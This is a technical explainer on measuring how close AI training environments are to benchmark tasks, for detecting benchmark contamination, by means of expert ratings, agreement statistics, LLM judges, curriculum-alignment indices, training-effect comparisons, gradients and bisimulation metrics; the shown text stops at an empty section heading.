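Word overlap, file hashes and embeddings don't show clearly how close environment B is to task E. Someone who knows machine learning can judge this directly by reading both and estimating how much practice on one would help an agent with the other. This estimate is an opinion, so a developer who wants to rely on it should ask several people the same question under the same conditions and check how well their answers agree.

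### Designing a rating study

Raters should see every part of both environments: the instructions, a list of the files with some sample data, the tools, the grader's code and the limits. A rater who saw only the instructions could tell that A and E both concern tumors in tissue images, but not that they use the same images.

A suitable question is "If an agent had learned to solve the first task, how much would that help it solve the second?" The order of the tasks matters. Suppose an environment requires the agent to repair D's sales table and then forecast next month's sales. An agent that can do both steps can also do D, but an agent that can only do D still has to learn forecasting. To judge contamination, a developer needs to know how much the training environment helps with the evaluation task, not the reverse.

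Each point on the scale needs a definition, or one rater's 3 will be another's 1. A scale from 0 to 4 might look like this:

| Rating | How much the first task helps with the second | Example with E as the second task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not at all, beyond basic use of the tools | D, the damaged sales table |
| 1 | General working habits carry over | A contest to predict house prices |
| 2 | The outline of the solution carries over | C, the leaf disease contest |
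| 3 | Most of the solution carries over, but some parts need redesign | Cancer patches from another hospital, with a different stain |
| 4 | A finished solution works almost unchanged | A, with the same images |

B isn't in the table because experts could reasonably give it any rating from 1 to 3. One expert might focus on the script's outline, which is the same for both tasks. Another might notice that hand-written features are enough for 150 synthetic road images and conclude that the agent would learn little about classifying tissue.

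Raters shouldn't see one another's answers or know which task belongs to a benchmark, who made the training environment, or how the trained agent scored. Showing some pairs in reverse order keeps raters from using the order to identify the benchmark task. If the study compares people with a model judge, both need the same information. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a study of agents that use tools and images, three experts labeled 100 agent runs without seeing the judge's verdicts. They had exactly the same material as the judge, so any disagreement came from judgment rather than missing facts.

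Near-duplicates are rare, so a random sample of pairs would contain hardly any. It's better to draw pairs from every level of embedding similarity, including the lowest, and to add some calibration pairs whose correct rating is already known. For example, two versions of the same MLE-bench competition, one with the original description and one with a rewritten description, should get a 4, so a rater who gives them a 2 has misunderstood the scale.

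### Measuring agreement

Suppose that two raters judge 100 pairs, and the developer counts ratings of 3 and 4 as "close".

| | Rater 2: close | Rater 2: not close | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: close | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Rater 1: not close | 4 | 86 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The raters agree on 92 pairs, which sounds impressive. But if each had picked 10 pairs at random, they would still have agreed on about 82, because most pairs are "not close" for both. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance, then

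$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here p_e is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.82, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.56. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The kappa of 0.56 is less misleading than the raw agreement of 0.92 because, as the table shows, the raters agreed on only six of the 14 pairs that at least one of them called close.

*D3-Gym* (2026), which presents environments for data-driven science, reports almost the same raw agreement but a much higher kappa. A model judge and one of the paper's authors agreed on 48 of 52 task outputs (92.3%), with a kappa of 0.85. The judge accepted about half of the outputs, so chance agreement was only about 50%. Raw agreement can therefore make weak ratings look strong when near-duplicates are rare.

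On the full scale from 0 to 4, a disagreement between 3 and 4 matters less than one between 0 and 4. Quadratic-weighted kappa therefore penalizes each disagreement by the square of the gap, so a two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap. *LiveMCP-101* (2025) uses it to measure agreement between experts and a model judge in rating tool-using agents, and reports values above 0.85 for the agents' results and above 0.78 for their trajectories.

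A model can't be expected to agree with experts more closely than the experts agree with each other. In *Agentic Insight Generation in VSM Simulations* (2026), two experts independently rated an agent's answers on a scale equivalent to 0 to 100. Their ratings differed by 10.67 points on average, which the paper treats as the realistic limit for a model. A model judge's decisions can also vary between runs. *SkillForgeBench* (2026) compares two runs of one judge with a human on 941 decisions. Each run differed from the human on about 3.5% of them, roughly as often as the two runs differed from each other.

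All of these studies concern what an agent did, which a judge can check against a rubric. Rating the similarity of tasks requires a prediction about learning, so a judge that does well at the first may do badly at the second. There is less evidence on similarity ratings, and it is less encouraging, because Xin's reviewers disagreed with one another and the judge that Spiesberger and colleagues used made errors. None of these studies tested whether model judges and experts agree on the similarity of ML research tasks.

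### What experts notice and where they go wrong

Experts can recognize when two tasks require the same trick, even if the tasks describe different problems. In E, patches from the same tissue slide look alike, so if an agent holds out random patches for validation, its training data will contain near-copies of them and its validation score will be too high. The agent needs to hold out whole slides instead. Similarly, in a contest to predict machine failures from vibration recordings, with hundreds of recordings per machine, the agent needs to hold out whole machines. The two tasks have different words, files and kinds of data, but an experienced competitor would see at once that the same mistake inflates the validation score in both.

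The competitor may still not know how to rate the pair. One expert will call holding out whole groups a general habit that every ML engineer should have and give the pair a 1. Another will say that this skill decides who wins both contests and give the pair a 3. They agree on the facts but disagree about how general the skill is, so more training in using the scale won't resolve their disagreement. Asking raters to write down which step carries over at least lets a developer see why the ratings differ.

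Hindsight can inflate similarity ratings. Once raters know the winning solutions, a step shared by the environment and the evaluation task looks obvious, even though an agent starting from the instructions might not find it. Knowing that the agent's score rose after training has the same effect, since raters will look for similarities that explain the rise. One precaution is to collect ratings both before and after showing raters the solutions.

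Experts also respond to surface features. Webb (1997), in *Criteria for Alignment of Expectations and Assessments in Mathematics and Science Education*, describes an international comparison of school mathematics and science in which teachers judged whether test questions matched their curriculum. They tended to accept questions in a familiar form and reject questions on the same content in an unfamiliar form. Examples of students' work reduced the problem. By analogy, raters might overrate C because it has the same folders and format checker as E. Seeing an agent's solutions to both might correct this, but raters would then be judging with more hindsight.

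In the same study, national committees rated the match between curriculum and test twice, two years apart. The members were the same both times, but the results were unstable. Webb recommends at least five reviewers, partly so that reliability can be measured.

The greatest obstacle to expert rating is the time it takes. If each pair takes ten minutes, one rater would need 12,500 hours, or about six years of full-time work, to compare 1,000 environments with 75 evaluation tasks. Rating only the ten environments that embeddings rank nearest to each evaluation task cuts this to 125 hours per rater. But the vibration contest would never make E's shortlist, so the experts would miss the kind of match they are best at finding. Training also takes time, and Webb reports that one project needed at least four days to prepare three-person teams to compare teaching materials with learning goals reliably.

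### Gym-Anything: a model's ratings and a graph

A language model can rate far more pairs than people can. Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck (2026), in *Gym-Anything*, used one to separate training tasks from test tasks in CUA-World, a collection of about 12,000 tasks in which an agent operates ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard. Language models had generated up to 80 tasks for each of 200 programs, so some near-copies were likely. The procedure has five steps:

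1. For each pair of tasks in the same program, the judge reads both descriptions and answers with a single digit from 1 to 8.
2. Every task becomes a point in a graph, and a score of 4 or higher adds a link between two tasks.
3. A search finds the connected components. These are groups in which a path of links leads from any task to any other.
4. Starting with the largest group, the program assigns each one entirely to training or entirely to test, whichever is further from its target size. (The paper's main text calls this assignment random, but its appendix gives the size rule.)
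5. A final check confirms that no link crosses between training and test.

The scale, with the wording from the prompt, produced these results on 434,699 pairs:

| Score | Label | Definition | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not similar | "Completely unrelated tasks" | About 1% together with score 2 |
| 2 | Somewhat similar | "Minor thematic overlap but fundamentally different tasks" | See score 1 |
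| 3 | Some steps similar | Some shared substeps, but "distinctly different end goals" | 98.2% |
| 4 | Very similar | "knowing how to do one would directly help with the other" | 1,354 |
| 5 | Same, rephrased | "Essentially the same task with different wording" | 517 |
| 6 | Duplicate | "Identical or near-identical tasks" | 197 |
| 7 | Subset | "Task 1 is a strict subset of Task 2" | 467 |
| 8 | Superset | "Task 1 is a strict superset of Task 2" | 312 |

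The judge flagged 2,847 pairs, or 0.65%. Its scores don't form a single scale of closeness, because a task that is part of another (scored 7) isn't more similar to it than a duplicate is (scored 6). This doesn't matter when the score is used only for a cut-off at 4, but it would make an average score or a weighted kappa meaningless.

Nearly half of the flagged pairs got a 4, a score that the prompt defines in two ways. One definition is the sentence in the table, and the other limits 4 to tasks that are "nearly interchangeable". Practice on B would directly help with E, but the two are not interchangeable, so the pair should get a 4 under the first definition and a 3 under the second. The ambiguity therefore falls exactly at the cut-off for flagging. The judge is also instructed to be "liberal", meaning reluctant to flag, although the paper describes the check as conservative.

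Aggarwal and colleagues checked the results by hand and report that the judge flagged several pairs that weren't contaminated and missed very few that were, but they give no numbers. They also built a web page where reviewers can inspect flagged pairs and overrule the judge. Reviewing flagged pairs catches false alarms but not misses, which are among the 431,852 pairs that the judge didn't flag. If one in 1,000 of those were a near-copy, the judge would have missed about 430, and someone who read 1,000 of them at random would expect to find only one.

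The judge could miss two other kinds of overlap. It compared tasks only within the same program, and comparing all 12,000 tasks with each other would have taken about 73 million ratings. CUA-World includes both Microsoft Excel and LibreOffice Calc, so a spreadsheet task in training could closely match a test task for the other program. An ML developer who compared tasks only within one collection would similarly miss a competition included in both MLE-bench and MLE-Dojo. The judge also rated descriptions without files or graders, so it would miss shared data like that of A and E.

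### How chains join unlike tasks

The graph can put two tasks in one group even if the judge finds them dissimilar. Take three tasks:

- D: repair the damaged sales table.
- F: repair the damaged sales table, then forecast next month's sales.
- G: forecast next month's sales from a clean table.

D and G are both subsets of F, so the judge should link both to F. This puts D and G in the same group, although one is about cleaning data and the other about building a model. Links of this type are common in CUA-World, where 779 of the 2,847 flagged pairs (27%) are subsets or supersets. Chains can also form by gradual change. Tissue patches with one stain may resemble patches with another, which may resemble photographs of skin, which may resemble photographs of leaves, even though the first tissue patches and the leaves have little in common.

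This is a small drawback when splitting tasks into training and test sets. If no flagged pair may cross the split, D, F and G have to stay together unless the developer discards F. In CUA-World, 94.3% of the 10,618 groups contain a single task, and the remaining 600 or so contain an average of three or four tasks each. Some could be much larger, since the published statistics don't include the size of the largest group.

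Chains cause more problems when a developer compares a training set with someone else's benchmark, because the developer can't move the evaluation tasks and can only delete environments. If G were the evaluation task, deleting its whole group would remove D along with F, even though a model would learn nothing about forecasting from repairing tables. Deleting only G's direct neighbors would remove F and keep D.

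### Webb's criteria

Schools have long compared practice with tests, but they worry about too little similarity rather than too much. Education authorities want a test to match what schools are supposed to teach, and they regard a poor match as unfair to students. *Evaluating Alignment Between Curriculum, Assessment, and Instruction* (Martone and Sireci, 2009) reviews the three most common methods for judging this match. In Webb's method, reviewers match every test item to the objectives it measures. An objective is a specific skill, such as ordering numbers up to a million, and it belongs to a standard, which is a broad area such as number sense. The reviewers then apply four criteria.

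| Criterion | Usual requirement for a school test | Possible counterpart for a training set |
|---|---|---|
| Categorical concurrence | On average, at least six matches for each standard | At least six environments for each kind of task in the benchmark |
| Depth of knowledge | At least half of the items matched to an objective demand as much thinking as it does, or more | At least half of the environments are as demanding as the evaluation tasks they match |
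| Range of knowledge | Items cover at least half of a standard's objectives | Environments cover at least half of the skills within each kind of task |
| Balance of representation | Items spread evenly over the objectives they cover | Environments spread evenly over the skills they cover |

The balance criterion has a formula. If the items cover O objectives, I_k items match objective k, and H is the total number of matches, then

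$$\text{balance}=1-\frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{O}\left|\frac{1}{O}-\frac{I_k}{H}\right|$$

Suppose that ten image environments cover four skills, with seven on classification and one on each of the others. An even spread would give each skill 25%, but the shares are 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%. The absolute differences from 25% add up to 0.9, and the balance is 1 minus half that sum, or 0.55. An even spread would have a balance of 1.

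Depth is the most useful measure to add for ML tasks, because none of the text measures captures it. When Webb applied the method to mathematics tests in four American states, the test items generally required less thinking than the objectives did. Similarly, a collection of tiny synthetic contests might cover every kind of task in a benchmark, evenly and with plenty of examples, but reward methods too simple to work on the benchmark's real tasks.

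Webb's minimums don't transfer as easily. Webb chose six matches because a score based on fewer items would be unreliable, and half of the items because most pass marks require students to answer more than half correctly. Both minimums are meant to ensure enough coverage, so they don't indicate how much is too much. A later paper on the method, *Issues Related to Judging the Alignment of Curriculum Standards and Assessments*, describes the acceptable levels as pragmatic decisions and leaves open how much alignment is good enough.

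Webb's method averages the reviewers' matches. Martone and Sireci criticize this because an average can hide disagreement about which objective an item matches. Achieve's method requires reviewers to reach consensus and records why a match is only partial, such as when an item covers just one part of an objective. Written reasons would help with B, where "same outline, much easier data" is more informative than a rating of 2.

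### Porter's alignment index

Porter's index reduces the comparison to one number. Porter, McMaken and colleagues (2010), in *Common Core Standards*, used it to compare American states' own school standards with the Common Core, a shared set that most states had just adopted. Three to five trained analysts sort the contents of each document into a grid of topics and levels of thinking, then convert the counts to proportions and average them. If x_i is category i's share of one document and y_i its share of the other, the index is

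$$P=1-\frac{1}{2}\sum_i|x_i-y_i|$$

The similarity score is 1 when the two documents have the same mix of categories and 0 when they have no category in common. Webb's balance formula is the same calculation, with an even spread across categories in place of the second document.

The index works just as well for environments. Suppose a training set is 60% tabular tasks, 20% image tasks and 20% text tasks, while the benchmark is 20% tabular, 50% image and 30% text.

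| Category | Training | Benchmark | Difference | Smaller share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Image | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Text | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Total | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

P is 1 − 0.8/2, or 0.6. Adding up the smaller share in each row also gives 0.6, so Porter and colleagues can interpret the index as the proportion of content that two documents share.

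To calculate P for MLE-bench, a developer would have several people independently sort its 75 competitions and the training environments into the same categories. The developer could follow the method of a study described by Martone and Sireci, in which ten experts assigned each item on a national science test to a content area. An item counted as properly classified if at least 70% of the experts chose the area the test's makers had intended.

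The choice of categories strongly affects the result. Suppose that all of the training set's image tasks ask the agent to locate objects, while the benchmark's 50% of image tasks consists of 45% classification and 5% locating objects. Splitting images into these two categories lowers the shared part from 0.2 to 0.05 and P from 0.6 to 0.45, although the tasks haven't changed. Splitting a category can lower P but never raise it. Porter and colleagues found a similar effect in school mathematics standards, where the average match was 0.25 when they compared single grades and 0.41 when they pooled grades 3 to 8, because states often teach the same topic in different years.

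Their mathematics grid has 1,085 cells (217 topics by five levels of thinking), and values on a grid that fine are usually low. The average index between a state's fourth-grade mathematics test and its own standards was only 0.30. This is partly due to chance, since two sets of ten tasks drawn at random from the same pool of 100 equally common categories would typically share about one category, for a P of about 0.1. *Estimating Critical Values for Strength of Alignment Among Curriculum, Assessments* uses simulations to estimate which values are unusual enough to count as evidence of strong or weak alignment. Without such a reference, a P of 0.6 over three categories can't be compared with a P of 0.6 over 1,000.

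How well alignment predicts results is also uncertain. Polikoff and Porter compared the content and quality of teachers' instruction with value-added scores, which estimate a teacher's effect on students' test results. They found a weak to nonexistent relationship, according to *State Value-Added Performance Measures Do Not Reflect the Content or Quality* (2014), a press release from the American Educational Research Association. The researchers took this as a reason to doubt the value-added scores, but the data would also fit the explanation that matching the mix of topics does little for test scores.

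For contamination, the more serious weakness is that P compares only the mix of tabular, image and text tasks. If the training set in the example has 1,000 environments and the developer replaces one image environment with an exact copy of E, P stays at 0.6. If 75 of the 1,000 environments were copies of the benchmark's 75 tasks and the other 925 kept the old mix, the training set would be 57% tabular, 22.25% image and 20.75% text, and P would rise only from 0.60 to 0.63. A comparison of file hashes would find all 75 copies.

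## Similarity measured by the effect of training

Expert raters predict how much practice on environment B would help an agent with task E. A developer can test that prediction by training one agent on B and another without it, then comparing their scores on E. Under this functional measure, an environment is similar to an evaluation task to the extent that training on it raises the score on that task more than scores on other tasks of the same skill. The developer doesn't have to choose which words, files or summaries to compare, but the measure takes at least two training runs, and the result depends on the baseline and the comparison tasks.

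### Gain on the target minus gain on a control

If T is the score on the benchmark under suspicion, called the target, and C is the score on a control benchmark, the measure is

$$D=\big(T_{\text{trained}}-T_{\text{baseline}}\big)-\big(C_{\text{trained}}-C_{\text{baseline}}\big)$$

Suppose training on a few hundred environments like B raises the target score from 40% to 52% and the control score from 30% to 35%. The gains are 12 and 5 points, so D is 7. A general improvement should appear on both benchmarks, so the extra 7 points probably come from something the environments share only with the target.

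The baseline should be a second training run of the same length on environments unlike the target, not the untrained model. If the target task requires a submission file and the control task doesn't, an untrained baseline would make D include the benefit of learning to write valid files, which the model could have learned in almost any environment.

The two benchmarks also need comparable scales. A rise from 90% to 95% halves a model's errors, while a rise from 30% to 35% removes only a fourteenth of them. The control can't be so easy that the model has no room to improve, or so hard that the model is guessing, as Olmo 3 nearly was on True Detective.

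Even with a good control, D is noisy because it combines four scores. If each score has an independent standard error of 3 points, D has a standard error of √(4 × 3²) = 6 points, so the 7 points in the example could easily be due to chance.

The meaning of D also depends on the control. With leaf disease contests as the control for E, D would measure what the agent learned about tissue images in particular. With MLS-Bench as the control, D would also include what the agent learned about prediction contests in general, so the same training run would probably get a higher value. D can be negative even when the training data contains disguised copies of the target, as happened when training on rewritten MBPP solutions raised the HumanEval score more than the MBPP score.

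### Training on the test set itself

No environment resembles a benchmark more than its own tasks do, so training on the test set should give roughly the largest possible gain on that benchmark. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how close ordinary training comes to this limit.

Many benchmarks have a training split, which contains different problems from the same source as the test split. Chen and colleagues trained one copy of a model on the training split and another on the test split, then tested both on the test split. Their Oracle Performance Gap (OPG) is

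$$\text{OPG}=\frac{P_{\text{test}}-P_{\text{train}}}{P_{\text{test}}}$$

where P_test is the accuracy of the copy trained on the test split and P_train that of the other copy. If they score 80% and 60%, the OPG is 25%.

The experiment used two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and four benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), GSM8K, DeepScaler (about 40,000 mathematics problems compiled by the team) and HeadQA (Spanish medical exams). The models trained with GRPO and got a reward for a correct final answer. Each accuracy is an average over ten evaluation runs. The last column below shows the gain from the training split divided by the gain from the test split.

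| Benchmark and model | Before training | After the training split | After the test split | OPG | Share of the test-split gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 3B | 62.2% | 64.6% | 64.6% | 0.00% | 100% |
| MATH, 7B | 68.8% | 74.0% | 74.0% | −0.05% | 101% |
| GSM8K, 3B | 83.0% | 87.0% | 88.0% | 1.07% | 81% |
| GSM8K, 7B | 88.4% | 91.7% | 91.9% | 0.16% | 96% |
| DeepScaler, 3B | 33.4% | 35.2% | 35.0% | −0.77% | 117% |
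| DeepScaler, 7B | 35.7% | 42.4% | 42.6% | 0.66% | 96% |
| HeadQA, 3B | 55.0% | 67.2% | 67.6% | 0.49% | 97% |
| HeadQA, 7B | 52.2% | 75.2% | 75.6% | 0.53% | 98% |

HeadQA provides the strongest evidence, because its scores rose by 12 to 23 points and the copies trained on the two splits still ended within half a point of each other. The 3B result on MATH is much weaker evidence, because training on either split raised the score by only 2.4 points, which left little room for a gap. The OPG formula also makes gaps look small because it divides them by the whole score rather than by the gain from training. On GSM8K, the 3B model has an OPG of only 1.07%, but training on the training split raised its score only about four-fifths as much as training on the test split did.

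Chen and colleagues found that the result also held with another reinforcement-learning algorithm, with a Llama model and on three further question-answering benchmarks. The OPG never rose above about 1.1% in these tests.

After training on a tenth of the training split, the 7B model reached 72.9% on HeadQA, which is 90% of the gain it got from the whole split. It probably learned how to approach and answer such questions rather than new medical knowledge, and it could have learned that from either split.

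Chen and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers. With this method, the OPG ranged from 4.7% to 36%, which they present as the normal gap between seen and unseen problems. This contrast is weak because fine-tuning made most of the models worse. The 7B model fell from 68.8% to 64.2% on MATH even when it trained on the test answers. On HeadQA, both models' scores after fine-tuning on the test split match their scores before any training to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error in one of the tables.

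Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) offer a better comparison of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*. They added half the questions from six benchmarks to a model's training data. With the questions added during fine-tuning, along with worked answers from a stronger model, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 47.2% on the benchmarks, compared with 38.4% after clean fine-tuning, which left the questions out. With the questions added to a short run of reinforcement learning instead, the model scored 39.7%, compared with 40.5% after a clean run.

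This doesn't make it harmless to train on test tasks with reinforcement learning. The small model that Yang and colleagues trained for days on single MLE-bench competitions improved enough to beat much stronger models. The effect may also depend on difficulty. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues sorted MATH problems into five levels, trained a separate 7B model on each, and tested every model on all five sets of training problems. The model trained on the set being tested beat the average of the other four by 2.6 points at the easiest level and by 9.1 points at the hardest. Repetition may not explain all of this advantage, because that model had also practiced at the matching difficulty. Still, ML research tasks are closer to the hard end, so a low OPG on school mathematics may not carry over to them.

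Chen and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks can no longer distinguish general ability from fitting the benchmark. The models may instead have learned exactly the skill the benchmark measures, and the OPG can't separate these explanations because it has no control. The OPG does show that a training split with the same genre and grader as the test, but different problems, can be functionally as close to the test as the test itself.

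To see how far such gains extend, the team trained models on 2,000 problems with very similar embeddings and tested them on five groups of 80 problems at increasing embedding distance.

| Model | Closest | Second | Third | Fourth | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B: change in accuracy | +2.25 | +1.25 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −3.75 |
| 7B: change in accuracy | +7.25 | +6.50 | +5.00 | +1.25 | −2.50 |

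Here, embedding distance predicted the effect of training, unlike in Spiesberger and colleagues' tests with close non-duplicates. The order is the same for both models, but each problem is worth 1.25 points, so the losses amount to only two or three problems. The farthest problems may also differ in subject or difficulty, so distance alone may not explain the decline.

### A leak that also raises the control

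D can identify copying only if copied test items improve performance on the target but not on the control. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (Kocyigit and Yildirim, 2026) found that whether they do depends on how the model is trained after the leak.

Kocyigit and Yildirim started from four small models in the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, and trained two versions of each on another 25 billion tokens (short pieces of text) of web pages, code and mathematics. For one version, they mixed five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test items into the first 2 billion tokens. They then trained both versions on a benchmark's official training split, using either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO. This last stage contained no test items, so any advantage of the contaminated version came from the earlier leak.

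Before the last stage of training, the contaminated and clean versions scored about the same, as though the leak no longer had any effect. After that stage, the contaminated version scored higher on the leaked benchmarks, by more than 2 points in nearly every case and by up to 4. It had evidently retained something from the test items that raised its scores only after further training.

The controls were GSMPlus for mathematics and HumanEval for code. The contaminated version's lead on the controls did not grow after fine-tuning, but it did after GRPO, although less than on the leaked benchmarks. Kocyigit and Yildirim subtract the lead on GSMPlus from the lead on GSM8K, which gives D with the clean version as the baseline. This difference was larger in larger models after fine-tuning, but after GRPO it was smaller in larger models and in some cases negative.

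If the same leaked test items give a model a 4-point lead on the target after either fine-tuning or GRPO, D can still differ between the two methods. It is 4 if fine-tuning leaves the control unchanged, but 0 if GRPO produces the same 4-point lead on the control. A value near zero therefore doesn't prove that the training data was clean. Nor does a high value prove that test items were copied, since new stories built on MuSR's templates raised MuSR scores about as much as exact copies did.

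The mathematics result has another possible explanation. GSMPlus consists of edited GSM8K questions, so a model that saw the originals may have seen near-duplicates of the control. Kocyigit and Yildirim chose GSMPlus because it is comparable to GSM8K in difficulty and subject, but that closeness makes it a doubtful control. HumanEval avoids this problem, though the code results cover only the larger models. The error bars also exclude variation between training runs, which matters when the differences are a few points. GRPO may well turn leaked material into a broader skill, but the size of that effect remains uncertain after these experiments.

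### MLExpert

MLExpert trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters, on Kaggle-style environments and tested it on several kinds of ML research, so its results look like a natural case for D.

According to *MLExpert*, most of the tasks came from finished Kaggle competitions. Language-model agents filtered a catalog of 11,649 competitions, keeping those with at least 50 teams and no more than 200 GB of data. The agents wrote scripts to split each competition's data and score submissions. Human reviewers rejected six of the resulting 160 tasks for faulty labels or scoring, leaving 154. The developers added 134 tasks from MLE-Dojo after removing every competition that overlapped with MLE-bench. They also built scientific tasks from 164 papers in Nature-family journals, following NatureBench's method but excluding its test tasks.

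Training had three stages. In the first, the model imitated recorded solutions to general coding and tool-use tasks. In the second, it imitated solutions by two stronger models to the Kaggle and scientific tasks, 636 recorded runs in all. The third stage was reinforcement learning, with a reward after every experiment instead of only at the end of a run:

| Result of the experiment | Reward |
|---|---|
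| The agent caused an error | −1.0 |
| No error, but nothing to score | −0.6 |
| Valid submission below medal level | −0.4 |
| Bronze or silver | 1.0 |
| Gold | 2.0 |

From the second valid submission on, the reward rose by 0.2 if the score was higher than the previous one and fell by 0.2 if it was lower. The training environments shared MLE-bench's genre and medal-based grading, and many probably shared its templates. The developers removed overlap only in the data layer.

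The medal rate on MLE-bench Lite, averaged over three runs, rose at every stage:

| Model | Medal rate | Gain from this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.9% | – |
| After general agent tasks | 47.0% | 9.1 points |
| After imitation on Kaggle and scientific tasks | 62.1% | 15.1 points |
| After reinforcement learning | 72.7% | 10.6 points |

About a quarter of the total gain came from the first stage, which used general coding and tool-use tasks. For measuring what the ML tasks contributed, 47.0% is therefore a better baseline than 37.9%, though a run on general tasks as long as all three stages would provide a better one still. When the developers trained the same fine-tuned model with ordinary GRPO instead of their own reinforcement-learning algorithm, its medal rate fell from 62.1% to 56.1%. Functional similarity therefore depends on the model and the training method as well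 as the two tasks.

The improvement didn't depend on the harness. With Claude Code, the medal rate rose from 42.4% to 69.7%. The model also improved on other tasks, including one where it wrote a program to help GPT-4.1-nano, a small fixed model, solve AIME problems.

| Benchmark | Score | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench Lite, 22 tasks | Share with a medal | 37.9% | 72.7% | 34.8 points |
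| NatureBench Lite, 10 tasks | Share beating the published result by more than 10% | 0% | 50% | 50 points |
| NatureBench Lite, 10 tasks | Share at least matching the published result | 40% | 70% | 30 points |
| MLS-Bench-Lite, 12 selected tasks | Average reward from 0 to 1 | 0.322 | 0.425 | 0.104 |
| AIME program, problems from three unused years | Accuracy | 23.3% | 43.7% | 20.4 points |

The difference between two of these gains depends heavily on which measures are compared. With MLE-bench Lite as the target, D is −15.2 if the control is the share of NatureBench tasks on which the model beat the published result, and 4.8 if it is the share on which the model at least matched it. D is 24.4 if the control is the MLS-Bench reward treated as a percentage. These values differ mostly because the measures use different units. An MLE-bench medal depends on how human competitors scored, a NatureBench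 success depends on one published number, and the MLS-Bench reward gives partial credit.

The samples are also small. The developers tested MLExpert only once on NatureBench Lite, where it succeeded on five of ten tasks, so a 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 19% to 81%. On MLS-Bench-Lite, four of the 12 tasks account for 87% of the total gain.

NatureBench would be a poor control even with better statistics, because the model trained on tasks built in the same way. MLS-Bench is a better control because the paper describes no training tasks that resemble its tasks. The gain on MLS-Bench suggests that some of what the model learned extends beyond Kaggle contests, but it doesn't show how much.

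Comparing MLExpert with another model avoids the problem of units. MLExpert matched GLM-5.3, a larger model, on MLE-bench Lite and on the share of NatureBench tasks where it beat the published result. On the AIME task, it closed 82% of the gap between its starting model and GLM-5.3. A model that had learned only to win Kaggle medals would probably have lagged further behind GLM-5.3 outside MLE-bench Lite. But an older version of GLM produced most of the solutions that MLExpert imitated, and that alone could explain why the two models have similar strengths.

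### Gradients as a cheaper estimate

Measuring the effect of 1,000 environments separately would take 1,000 training runs. A cheaper method estimates the effect from gradients, the directions in which training would push the model's weights. If a small training step on environment a moves the weights by −ηg_a, where η is the step size and g_a is the gradient of the error, the error on task b changes by approximately

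$$\Delta L_b\approx-\eta\,g_a\cdot g_b$$

Suppose a model has two weights, its gradients on tasks a and b are g_a = (3, 4) and g_b = (4, 3), and the step size is 0.01. The product g_a · g_b is 12 + 12 = 24, so a training step on a lowers the error on b by about 0.24. If g_b is (−4, 3) instead, the product is 0 and the step leaves the error on b roughly unchanged.

LESS, a method that Xia, Malladi and colleagues published in 2024, uses this idea to choose training examples for a particular skill:

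1. It trains the model briefly on a small sample of the data and saves several checkpoints.
2. At each checkpoint, it computes a gradient for every training example and for a few examples of the target skill. It uses only a small set of added weights, which keeps the calculation manageable.
3. It compresses the gradients to a few thousand numbers each, in a way that roughly preserves the angles between them.
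4. It scores each training example by the cosine similarity between its gradient and the target's, summed over the checkpoints, and keeps the highest-scoring examples.

LESS uses cosine similarity so that short examples, which tend to have large gradients, don't dominate the selection. Task2Vec also compares tasks by gradients, but it uses those of an image classifier. LESS uses the language model's own gradients, so it could detect that scripts for B and E have the same outline even if the images have nothing in common.

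LESS was designed for supervised fine-tuning, where every example comes with an answer. For reinforcement learning, a developer could substitute the REINFORCE gradient, which requires several attempts at each environment and each evaluation task. This would still take much less compute than 1,000 training runs. But if every attempt at a task gets the same reward, as when none produces a valid submission, the difference from the baseline is zero and so is the gradient. The method would then give no information about the hardest tasks. Gradients also predict only the effect of the next small update, while an agent's behavior can change a great deal over hundreds of updates.

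### Bisimulation metrics

Reinforcement-learning theory has an exact notion of distance between environments. It treats each environment as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state, and rewards. A bisimulation metric defines the distance between state s in one environment and state t in another as

$$d(s,t)=\max_a\Big(|R(s,a)-R(t,a)|+\gamma\,W_d\big(P(\cdot\mid s,a),P(\cdot\mid t,a)\big)\Big)$$

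The first term is the difference in immediate reward for action a. The second compares the probabilities of the next states, which P gives. W_d is the optimal-transport distance between these probability distributions, with d as the distance between states, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Since d appears on both sides, a program starts with all distances at zero and recalculates them until they settle. The distance between two environments is then the distance between their starting states.

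In a simplified version of B and E, the agent chooses between hand-written features and a neural network. Both earn 0.9 on B's synthetic roads, but on E's tissue slides the features earn 0.6 and the network 0.9. The episode ends after one action, so d is the larger of |0.9 − 0.6| and |0.9 − 0.9|, which is 0.3. This captures a difference that n-grams and summaries of the template would miss. The best achievable total rewards in the two environments, with later rewards discounted by γ, are also guaranteed to differ by at most d.

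The calculation is feasible for small grids and simple games but not for an agent that writes text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible commands of 20 tokens, and each state includes every file on the disk. Nobody can list these states, let alone estimate the probability of moving between them.

Even if someone could compute this distance, taking the maximum over actions would make it misleading. A script that uses A's folder names might earn a high reward in A and crash in E. The distance would then be large even if A and E were nearly identical and an agent could fix the paths in one step. A more useful distance would consider only sensible actions and match those that do the same job in A and E, but choosing them requires the kind of judgment the formula was meant to replace.

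### Looking for traces in the model

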